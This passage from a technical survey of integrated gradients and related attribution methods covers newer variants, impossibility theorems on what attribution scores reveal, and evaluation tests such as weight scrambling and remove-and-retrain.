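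They also ran a test that does not need marked objects. They argue that if a path runs from a photograph through two random points and back, every pixel's total score should be zero, because the input and the baseline are the same picture. They computed the scores for each of the three legs and added them up. The mean squared error was four to five times smaller for Guided IG than for IG on two of the classifiers, and 3.6 times smaller on the third. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guided IG aims to keep each contribution small, which also makes the errors small.

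The comparison by Myana and colleagues is less favourable to Guided IG. Its maps were less noisy than IG's, but they overlapped less with the marked objects on all six classifiers. On ResNet101, the overlap was 0.045 for Guided IG and 0.078 for IG, where 1 would be a perfect match. Guided IG also did worse on all six in a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's confidence falls.

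This result has several limitations. Myana and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they do not say whether they used anchors. Their overlap measure also depends on the sizes of the scores, while the original paper's measure depends only on their order. A map with a few very large scores can therefore do badly on Myana's measure and well on the original one.

### Three variants from 2026

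Three newer methods keep the straight-line path but convert the gradients along it into scores differently. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to points near the input. Causal IG, by Michiels and colleagues, passes some of a feature's credit to its causes. Entropy-regularized IG (ERIG), by Myana and colleagues, uses a new rule to divide each step's change in output among the features. So far, only their developers appear to have tested them.

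| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Path-sampled IG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal IG | Yes | No | Yes, for a fixed causal model |
| ERIG | Yes | No | No |

### Path-sampled IG: reweighting the line

Path-sampled IG averages the IG scores over baselines chosen at random from the line between the original baseline and the input. If a baseline lies at position s on the line, IG uses only the slopes from s to the end. The slope at position α therefore counts whenever s is at most α. The probability of this is G(α), the cumulative distribution of s, so the score is

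(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If every position is equally likely, G(α) = α, and slopes near the input get the most weight. One can compute this as a weighted sum along a single line, with the same amount of computation as IG.

The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the sampled baselines. For the one-ReLU network at x = 2, the average output along the line is 0.75, so the score is 0.25, compared with 1 for IG. Reweighting brings back part of the saturation problem. Sensitivity(a) can also fail. The function 4x − 3x² is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but its average over that interval is also 1, so its only feature scores zero.

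Kamalov and colleagues prove that path-sampled IG reduces the variance caused by random noise in the slopes, to a third of IG's when the sampling is uniform. They checked this by adding artificial noise to the slopes of three formulas with three variables each, and in 1,000 trials the ratios were 0.336, 0.334 and 0.339. They did not test a trained network.

The reduction comes from making the scores smaller. In a linear model, weighting by α halves every score but reduces the typical size of the noise only to 58% of its former value. Doubling the weights restores the scores, but the noise is then about 15% larger than IG's, and its variance a third higher. Under this noise model, IG's equal weights give the lowest variance of any weights that leave a linear model's scores unchanged.

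The method also still depends on the original baseline. All the sampled baselines lie on one line, so if that line starts from a black image, a black pixel scores zero.

### Causal IG: crediting a feature's causes

Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. If a network bases its prediction on a gene's activity, IG attributes the prediction to the gene and may attribute none of it to the transcription factor that controls the gene. Causal IG uses a graph of which features cause which others and a model that predicts each feature from its causes.

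For example, let F = x₂, and suppose x₁ causes x₂, with x₂ = 2x₁ + residual. When the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₂ rises by 3, of which x₁ accounts for 2 and the residual for 1. IG gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 3. Causal IG gives x₁ an indirect score of 2 and x₂ a direct score of 1.

Michiels and colleagues describe this as routing the path along the causal graph, but they compute the slopes at the same inputs as IG. Their method differs from IG in which features it credits for each feature's change. The scores still add up to the same total, so completeness holds apart from numerical error. The method deliberately violates Dummy by giving x₁ a score even though the network does not use it. Sensitivity(a) holds only for the direct part of a score.

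The first test of causal IG used artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features, where the effect of changing each one was known. For features without causes of their own, causal IG ranked these effects almost perfectly. It did slightly better than a causal version of the Shapley value and took minutes instead of hours. The setting was favourable because the prediction model was linear and the method was given the true causal relations.

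They then used data on 6,941 genes from blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon, a protein that triggers immune defences. The causal graph came from a database of published knowledge. Causal IG ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than IG did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large, but IG was better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. In a separate check, removing or reversing connections in the graph made causal IG worse, while adding false ones did little harm.

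A biologist looking for causes may prefer causal IG scores, but they do not show which inputs the network uses. Michiels and colleagues themselves say that causal IG is not meant for debugging a model.

### Entropy-regularized IG: sharing out each step

In IG, each feature's part of a step is its slope times its movement. ERIG takes the total change in output over the step and gives feature i the share

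wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope with respect to feature i. The number τ controls how evenly the shares are spread, and Myana and colleagues usually set it to 3. The shares add up to 1, so the scores add up exactly to the total change in output, whatever the number of steps.

No share is ever zero, however, even for a feature that the network doesn't use. For example, let F = 2x₁ − x₂, with a third, unused feature and a path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). IG gives 2, −1 and 0, while ERIG with τ = 3 gives 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16. The unused feature gets credit, and the feature that lowers the output gets a positive score. ERIG scores are negative only where the output falls along the line.

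On the six ImageNet classifiers, ERIG maps overlapped with the marked objects 1.7 to 5.7 times as much as IG maps did. In tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, ERIG also did better than IG on most classifiers, but was about level with the best of the other methods.

The largest gains were in stability. When Myana and colleagues slightly altered the images given to ResNet101, the maximum change in the map was about 8,000 times smaller for ERIG than for IG. Much of this gap arises because ERIG's scores are smaller. Relative to the size of the scores in each map, the change was about 28 times smaller. A map that gave every pixel the same score would also be very stable, and ERIG approaches such a map as τ grows. Myana and colleagues found that their noise measure kept improving with τ even after the maps became worse at locating objects, and they warn that low noise does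 not guarantee a faithful explanation.

They also tried ERIG with twelve baselines. Plain colours gave similar results to black, but the effect of noise depended on the network. With normally distributed noise, the overlap fell from 0.132 to 0.032 for one classifier and only from 0.162 to 0.158 for another. The result for plain colours may not hold for IG. Unlike IG, ERIG does not multiply by the distance from the baseline, so it can assign credit to black pixels even when the baseline is black.

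## What an attribution says about how the model will behave

The function f(x) = 0.75x² − x is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and −0.25 at the input x = 1, so IG gives its only feature a score of −0.25. The slope at the input is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so raising the feature from there raises the output, to about −0.19 at x = 1.1, although a user might take the negative score to mean that the output would fall further.

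Both numbers are correct. The output falls until x = 2/3 and then climbs part of the way back. The IG score is negative because it measures the net change from 0 to 1, while the slope measures only the rate of change at x = 1. Any method that satisfies completeness gives −0.25 here, because the only feature has to receive the whole change in the output.

People use attributions to predict how a model will respond to changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the entry requirements for clinical trials. The study took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a requirement had no effect on the survival result. The paper proves that a large group of methods, including IG and SHAP, cannot guarantee that such conclusions are better than guesses. SHAP is a widely used method that averages Shapley values over baselines drawn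 from the data.

### The question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature changes by up to δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. The user chooses between them after seeing the attribution, and the choice may involve randomness.

Specificity and sensitivity measure how well the user's rule works. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis, over all the models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis, over all the models for which the second is true. Someone who ignores the attribution and randomly rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 for any other rate of guessing too.

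Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, whatever rule the user follows. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom: if the model is a sum of functions that each take a single feature, a feature's score must depend only on that feature's function. IG meets this condition.

The theorem has two further conditions:

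- The baseline lies outside the range of values that the user is asking about. If there are several baselines, some of them must lie outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Networks of ReLUs can do this if they are large enough.

The theorem applies to two common tasks. In recourse, a user who wants to change a model's decision, such as a refused loan, asks whether to raise or lower a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues define the right direction as the one in which the average output over a distance δ is higher. In spurious-feature detection, the user asks whether the model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The two hypotheses are that changing the feature by up to δ has no effect on the output, and that it changes the output by at least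 ε.

### Why one score fits opposite behaviours

The proof fixes the model near the input and changes it further away to give the attribution any chosen value. For example, suppose a model has one feature, the input is x = 1, the baseline is 0 and δ = 0.2. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the output can rise with slope 1, stay flat, or fall with slope −1, and in each case it equals 0 at x = 1.

Below 0.8, the model is a straight line with slope β. By completeness, the score is the change in the output from 0 to 1. The line contributes 0.8β to this change, and the stretch from 0.8 to 1 contributes 0.2, 0 or −0.2. We can therefore choose β to produce any score:

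| Output between 0.8 and 1.2 | β for a score of −1 | β for a score of 0 | β for a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | −1.5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Stays flat | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Falls | −1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

A user who sees a score of 1 cannot tell whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near the input. Knowing the outputs at the input and at the baseline wouldn't help, because the three models in each column give the same output at each point.

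The theorem follows from comparing a rising model and a falling model that have the same score. The user's rule depends only on the score, so it rejects "rising" with the same probability p for both models. The specificity is then at most 1 − p and the sensitivity at most p, so they add up to at most 1.

The other features' scores do not help either, because we can build one such function for each feature and add them together. The linearity condition then lets us choose every score separately.

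### Small changes and the simple gradient

The user can use the simple gradient to answer some questions about small changes. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ moves the output by more than εδ or by at most half that amount. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient is always correct if δ is small enough, whereas no rule based on a complete and linear method is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

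How small δ has to be depends on the model. A network could be flat between 0.99 and 1.01 and steep on either side. Its slope at x = 1 would be zero, like a constant function's, but changing x by 0.1 would have a large effect. The statement of the result uses one δ for a whole class of models, but in the proof δ can depend on the model. For one δ to work for the whole class, the models need a shared limit on how fast their slopes can change.

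Limiting how quickly a function's slope can change would not be enough to make IG reliable. Neither 0.75x² − x nor −0.25x has a slope that changes abruptly, and IG gives both a score of −0.25 at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. But at x = 1 the quadratic is rising and the straight line is falling.

### Experiments with trained networks

A theorem about all possible models may not describe the networks that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets. Five were tables covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The other three were sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, and objects and animals.

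For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained each network's decisions on 20 test examples. They examined every non-categorical feature in the tabular data and a sample of ten pixels in the image data.

To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each example and moved the feature to evenly spaced values within 10% of its range on either side. They then ran the network on the copies and compared its outputs with what the attribution suggested:

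| Task | Correct answer | Rule based on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Which way to move the feature | The direction with the higher average output | Raise it if the score is above a threshold |
| Whether the output depends on the feature | Yes, if the output varies more than it does for 80% of a comparison set | Yes, if the size of the score is above a threshold |

Bilodeau and colleagues repeated each test with 40 thresholds. IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the simple gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input, sometimes did much better than guessing. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing. The researchers suggest that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at the input was a better guide to their behaviour nearby.

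The rule for choosing a direction is unfair to IG, though. If a feature has a positive weight in a linear model, raising it raises the output. But the feature's IG score is its weight times its difference from the baseline, which is negative whenever the feature is below its baseline value. One of the two IG baselines in the experiment was the average of the data, so the rule would often give the wrong direction even for a linear model. SHAP scores have the same problem because they are also measured from an average.

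Dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline would fix the sign. The other IG baseline set every feature to its minimum, so the difference was never negative, and this baseline generally did better. The rule for detecting dependence has a related flaw, because a feature close to its baseline tends to get a small score even if the output depends on it strongly. These flaws weaken the experiments but not the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the scores, including dividing them by the differences.

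### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no rule works for every model in a rich class, but it leaves open how often a rule fails on the models people use. Attributions may therefore still be useful for networks with more regular behaviour.

To show that failures are not confined to unusual models, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They prove that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of these functions.

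The proof also assumes that the baselines average to zero, which makes a large difference. For n = 2, the signs disagree for 31% of the functions when the baselines are −0.8 and 0.8, for 15% when the only baseline is 0, and for 2% when the only baseline is 0.8.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns questions IG was not designed to answer. IG measures its scores from a baseline, and the theorem applies only if that baseline is outside the range the user is asking about. The theorem is therefore an objection to a common use of IG scores, not to their definition.

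Integrated gradients (IG) gives a score of zero to any feature that the output does not depend on, a property called dummy. A non-zero score therefore proves that the output depends on the feature somewhere. But a feature that affects the output can also score zero. For example, x² − x falls and then rises by the same amount between the baseline 0 and the input 1, so the score is 0 even though the slope at the input is 1.

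A feature's score is also an unsafe basis for conclusions about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises research on suppressor variables, which help a model despite having no statistical association with the quantity it predicts. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus some interference, and x₂ is the interference alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The simple gradient and IG with a baseline of zero both usually give x₂ a non-zero score. This score correctly reflects the model's use of x₂, but x₂ on its own carries no information about the signal.

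### Scores of zero across a whole dataset

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show, in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, that discarding a feature can be a mistake even if its SHAP values are close to zero on many inputs. In their example, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the output depends on it. SHAP combines feature values from different examples, so it also runs the model on points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points to make the first feature's SHAP values zero on the ring.

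The conclusion is provably safe if the scores are zero for every combination of values that the features take separately. The suggested way to apply this in practice is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. The result also extends to average scores that are small but not exactly zero.

A similar guarantee holds for IG. At each point on a straight line from the baseline, a feature's IG score is the integral of the output's slope with respect to that feature from the baseline to that point, multiplied by the feature's rate of change along the line. If the feature changes along the line and its score is zero at every point, the slope must also be zero at every point. The user therefore has to check the inputs between the baseline and the data as well as the data. If a feature's scores are zero throughout a box that contains the baseline, the output does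 not depend on that feature anywhere in the box.

It is also unsafe to discard a feature just because its simple gradient is zero at every data point, since the output may be saturated at those points. For example, the output might rise only when the feature is between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are no data.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use a different test of what an explanation reveals. They start with all the functions the model might be, keep those that give the observed output at the input, and then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last group is less able to fit random labels than the group that only had to match the output.

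By this definition, the simple gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. If a function fits the random labels, changing it only in a tiny region around the input can give it the required slope there without changing its value at any labelled point. The slope therefore barely restricts how the model could behave elsewhere.

The gradient becomes informative if there are limits on both the size of the slopes and how fast they change. A limit on size alone is not enough. A developer could report the gradient together with a distance within which it changes only slowly, which matches the condition needed for Bilodeau and colleagues' gradient rule.

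The proof by Günther and colleagues extends easily to IG with a single baseline and two or more features. They leave this question open, suggesting that IG might behave differently because its path covers a larger part of the input space. One can alter the function inside a thin tube around the line from baseline to input, so that it matches the original model there and has the same IG scores. A random labelled point has zero probability of lying exactly on the line, so the tube can be thin enough to miss all the labelled points. The proof may not extend to IG averaged over many baselines, since the lines can then fill the space.

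Günther and colleagues argue that explanation methods depend on the model's behaviour at other inputs, and that one cannot judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. They are replying to the objection that an explanation should only account for one decision, not reveal the whole function. They do not measure how much information an explanation carries, which is a more practical difficulty. Some accurate image classifiers have slopes that change gradually, but it is unclear how gradual the changes must be for a gradient to be useful.

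*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, the ranking of strongly correlated features, and presents a computer-checked proof that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being different models that fit the data about equally well, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a score reveals about one model.

### Recourse and stability

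Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if its attributions point towards a change that the user can make and that achieves the user's goal. It is robust if its attributions change gradually with the input, so that similar people get similar advice. The result applies even to methods that are neither complete nor linear.

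One of their examples is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. It accepts a picture if d² is at least 1, where d is the difference in brightness between the person and the background. The user can change d by at most 1. At d = 0.1, only raising d works, and at d = −0.1, only lowering it works. If an attribution gives the right direction at both points and changes gradually, it must be zero somewhere between them. There it gives no direction, although the user could still get the picture accepted.

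The simple gradient of d² is 2d, which gives the direction of increase everywhere except at d = 0. With a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients (IG) score is d². This score gives the wrong direction for every negative d if the user reads it as one, but dividing it by d corrects the sign.

Such problems arise near inputs where the best direction switches. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem can apply at any input, but only to methods that are both complete and linear.

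### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define what they want to know and then run the model on altered inputs to find out. In the opening example, running the model at x = 1.1 is enough to show that the output is higher there.

Suppose the output is 0 at the input, and a user checking for a spurious feature wants to know whether the output reaches ε when that feature rises by up to δ. The user can run the model at random points in that range and conclude that the feature matters if any output is positive. This test never raises a false alarm if the output stays at 0 throughout the range. If the output reaches ε at some point and its slope is never steeper than L, the output is also positive within a distance ε/L of that point, so enough runs will almost certainly detect it.

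For example, let L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. For a single feature, running the model five times, at increases of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, answers the question with certainty. IG takes more computation than those five runs and doesn't answer the question.

The number of runs needed grows quickly if several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detection, assuming that the region with positive outputs lies entirely inside the range being searched. If the region's centre is in a corner of that range, only 1/1,024 of the region lies inside, and the worst case takes over 22 million runs. The narrower question of what happens when one particular watermark is removed takes only one extra run to answer.

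*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies direct querying to loan decisions. It scores each feature by the share of its possible changes that would lead to approval. In the paper's example, a model refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would also lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. The applicant cannot change their age, so age scores 0.

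Cheon and colleagues also compared these scores with SHAP for an applicant a credit model had rejected. None of the four features with the largest SHAP scores offered a way to get approval. Some, such as age, could not be changed, and changing others, such as the share of available credit in use, would not have altered the decision. Direct querying found the only two features that could be changed alone to get approval, monthly income and having multiple credit lines. Even if every feature scores zero, changing several together may still lead to approval, but the user has to query those combinations separately.

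## Tests on classifiers: scrambled weights, removed pixels and manipulated maps

Because nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They scramble a network's weights to see whether the map changes, remove the highest-scoring pixels to see whether accuracy falls, or alter the picture slightly to see whether the map stays the same. Neither the simple gradient nor IG performs better in every test, and the tests have flaws.

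### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned. If random numbers replace them, the outputs become useless, and a map that explains the network should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods this way. Their main procedure works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute the map for a picture using the trained network.
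2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map for the same picture again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses Inception v3 and several small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. One of its similarity measures is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. The paper calculates it for both the signed scores and their absolute values.

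The simple gradient passed, because its maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. The results for IG were mixed. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed similar to the original ones. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Gradient × input behaved the same way.

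Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass. It failed the test because its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers had random weights.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test for IG on an Inception network. The rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random and stayed there as the scrambling continued.

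In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training pictures. It gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of them but does no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient maps again changed substantially. The IG maps changed mainly in their signs, and the digit was still clearly visible, so Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the maps for legitimate explanations.

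### Why the picture shows through

The picture remains visible in IG maps because IG multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline. In a linear model with a black baseline, a pixel's IG score is its weight times its brightness. If the weights are random, the gradient map is pure noise, and the IG map is that noise multiplied by the picture. Black pixels still score zero, and dark pixels tend to have scores closer to zero than bright ones.

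For example, take a linear model of three pixels with brightness 0, 0.1 and 1:

| | Pixel 1 (0) | Pixel 2 (0.1) | Pixel 3 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, trained | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Slopes, random | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| IG scores, trained | 0 | −0.1 | 3 |
| IG scores, random | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |

The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two sets of slopes is −0.5. For the IG scores it is 1, because brightness determines the order in both sets. With the signs kept, the rank correlation of the IG scores is −1, a complete reversal that a heat map of absolute values would hide.

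Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of IG, made this point in *A Note about*. They were replying to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that maps from random and trained networks were similar both to the eye and by rank correlation. The reply traced the result for IG to two choices in the analysis, dropping the signs and including pixels that match the baseline.

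Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, which inflates the correlation between the maps from before and after the weights are scrambled. Even if only half of the pixels score zero in both maps and the rest get independently random positive scores, the rank correlation is above 0.8.

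Sundararajan and Taly repeated the calculation using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation of the absolute scores then dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the picture, since multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

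The sum of the IG scores also approached zero, because a scrambled network no longer gives the correct digit a high logit. Readers usually can't see this change in a heat map, because the software rescales each map to use the full range of colours.

IG scores therefore depend on the weights, but this can be hard to see in a heat map. Sundararajan and Taly write that the original test did not show IG to be untrustworthy, but that they have not shown it to be trustworthy either. They agree that people need better ways to display attributions.

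The gradient map of an untrained network can still show the edges in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter across the picture, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In an area of uniform colour they are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge some are on and others off, so the edge stands out in the map.

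### Objections to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of the scrambled-weights test depends on the task. For example, a picture of a digit contains only the digit. If a trained and an untrained network both respond to it, a good method may give similar maps for both, and this similarity is not evidence against the method.

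They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy. The simple gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this version of the test after failing an earlier one. They did not test IG.

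Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. But if guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map of an ordinary photograph for a trained and a scrambled network, the user still cannot rely on that map to find faults in what the network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that tests with scrambled weights favour noisy methods. They analysed structural similarity, which compares two maps patch by patch and depends on the covariance of their scores. Independent noise has an expected covariance of zero, which gives almost the lowest similarity possible, so a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass with an excellent result. Because the gradients of deep networks can resemble noise, the simple gradient may owe part of its success to this advantage.

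Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful map should then give the lake low scores before and after scrambling. This argument no longer applies once every layer is random.

Residual networks raise a further problem, because part of the signal bypasses each layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes were still correlated with the originals, and the map changed little. A faithful map should stay largely the same in this case, because the network had not changed much.

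They also ranked the methods by covering parts of a photograph with a blurred copy and comparing the change in the output with the scores each method gave those parts. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the simple gradient, gradient × input and IG. So the method that did worst when the weights were random did better than IG when parts of the picture were covered. A map can do well in tests that cover or remove pixels just by marking where the object is, as Srinivas and Fleuret found when they used one network's gradients to choose pixels for another.

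### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

A deletion test removes pixels in batches, from highest score to lowest, by replacing them with a neutral colour. After each batch, the researcher runs the network again and records its output for the original class. Plotting this output against the share of pixels removed gives a deletion curve. If the scores are good, the curve should drop quickly, so a smaller area under it counts as a better result.

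The difficulty is that the network was not trained on photographs with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters by removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information the classifier needed, so the drop to 0.5% was mainly due to the pictures' unfamiliar appearance.

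Their alternative, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", repeats the training after each removal:

1. Use the original network to score every pixel in the training and test pictures.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy means that the scores found more of the useful pixels.

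They also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector. Neither ranking uses the network, so any useful method should beat both. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracy of the retrained networks was:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
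| Simple gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| IG | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Squared gradients, averaged | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Squared IG scores, averaged | 29.4% | 14.9% | 27.8% |

The simple gradient and IG both did worse than random removal on all three datasets at all five levels, and IG always did worse than the simple gradient. The last two rows show a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the scores for 15 noisy copies of the picture before averaging them. This variant did far better than random removal, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

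The results were poor partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, which put pixels with large negative scores last even if the network relied on them heavily. When they squared the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as absolute values, the simple gradient and IG both did slightly better than random. Dropping the signs helped in this test, although it hid a real change in the scrambling test.

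*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also ran ROAR, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order IG ranked them, the retrained network's accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Methods with smoother maps did better, and smoothing the paper's own maps improved their result.

### What retraining measures

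Accuracy can stay high in ROAR even if the removed pixels were important to the original network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the retrained network may find the same information in the remaining pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason they test several levels of removal.

Another objection is that the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the scores explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore reveals more about which features are important in the dataset than about one particular model.

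Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an artificial example that illustrates the difference. Their data have 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, but a shared disturbance affects all 16. They remove the 12 uninformative features first, which they consider the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, which they regard as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy does not fall until they start removing the informative features.

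But the original model does use the uninformative features to cancel the disturbance, just as the model x₁ − x₂ uses the interference in x₂ to recover the signal in x₁. Removing them harms the original model, so an attribution that gives them high scores is not necessarily wrong. ROAR shows only that a new model could work without them.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* notes that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map marks a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the network might learn to recognise the species from the outline. The map would then score poorly because it was accurate. Random holes give no such clue, which may be part of why random removal is hard to beat.

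The shape of the holes matters in another way too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a workshop in 2026, removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs. Neither choice depends on the network, but the retrained accuracy was very different:

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
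| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Maps that mark compact areas have an advantage over speckled ones, because removing a rectangle can hide a whole head or wing, while scattered holes leave some of every part visible. To test this, Song and colleagues blurred the maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, three levels of removal and nine kinds of map. In ROAD, a variant meant to reduce the clues from the shape of the holes, it improved the result in 78 of 81.

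As an extreme case, suppose a picture has two independent pixels and the label depends only on the first. A method that always ranks the first pixel higher gets the best possible ROAR result, even if it doesn't use the network. Song and colleagues prove a version of this in which processing the scores removes all their information about the network and improves the ROAR result.

These findings also suggest that the squared versions of SmoothGrad may owe some of their large advantage to the compactness of their maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that those methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the picture. Song and colleagues used only residual networks, and many of the individual differences were small, but their direction was consistent.

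### Changing the map without changing the prediction

An explanation is hard to trust if an invisible change to the picture can alter it. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019, as Myana and colleagues recount, that such changes can drastically alter gradient-based maps without changing the prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, attackers can produce arbitrary maps with a negligible effect on the prediction.

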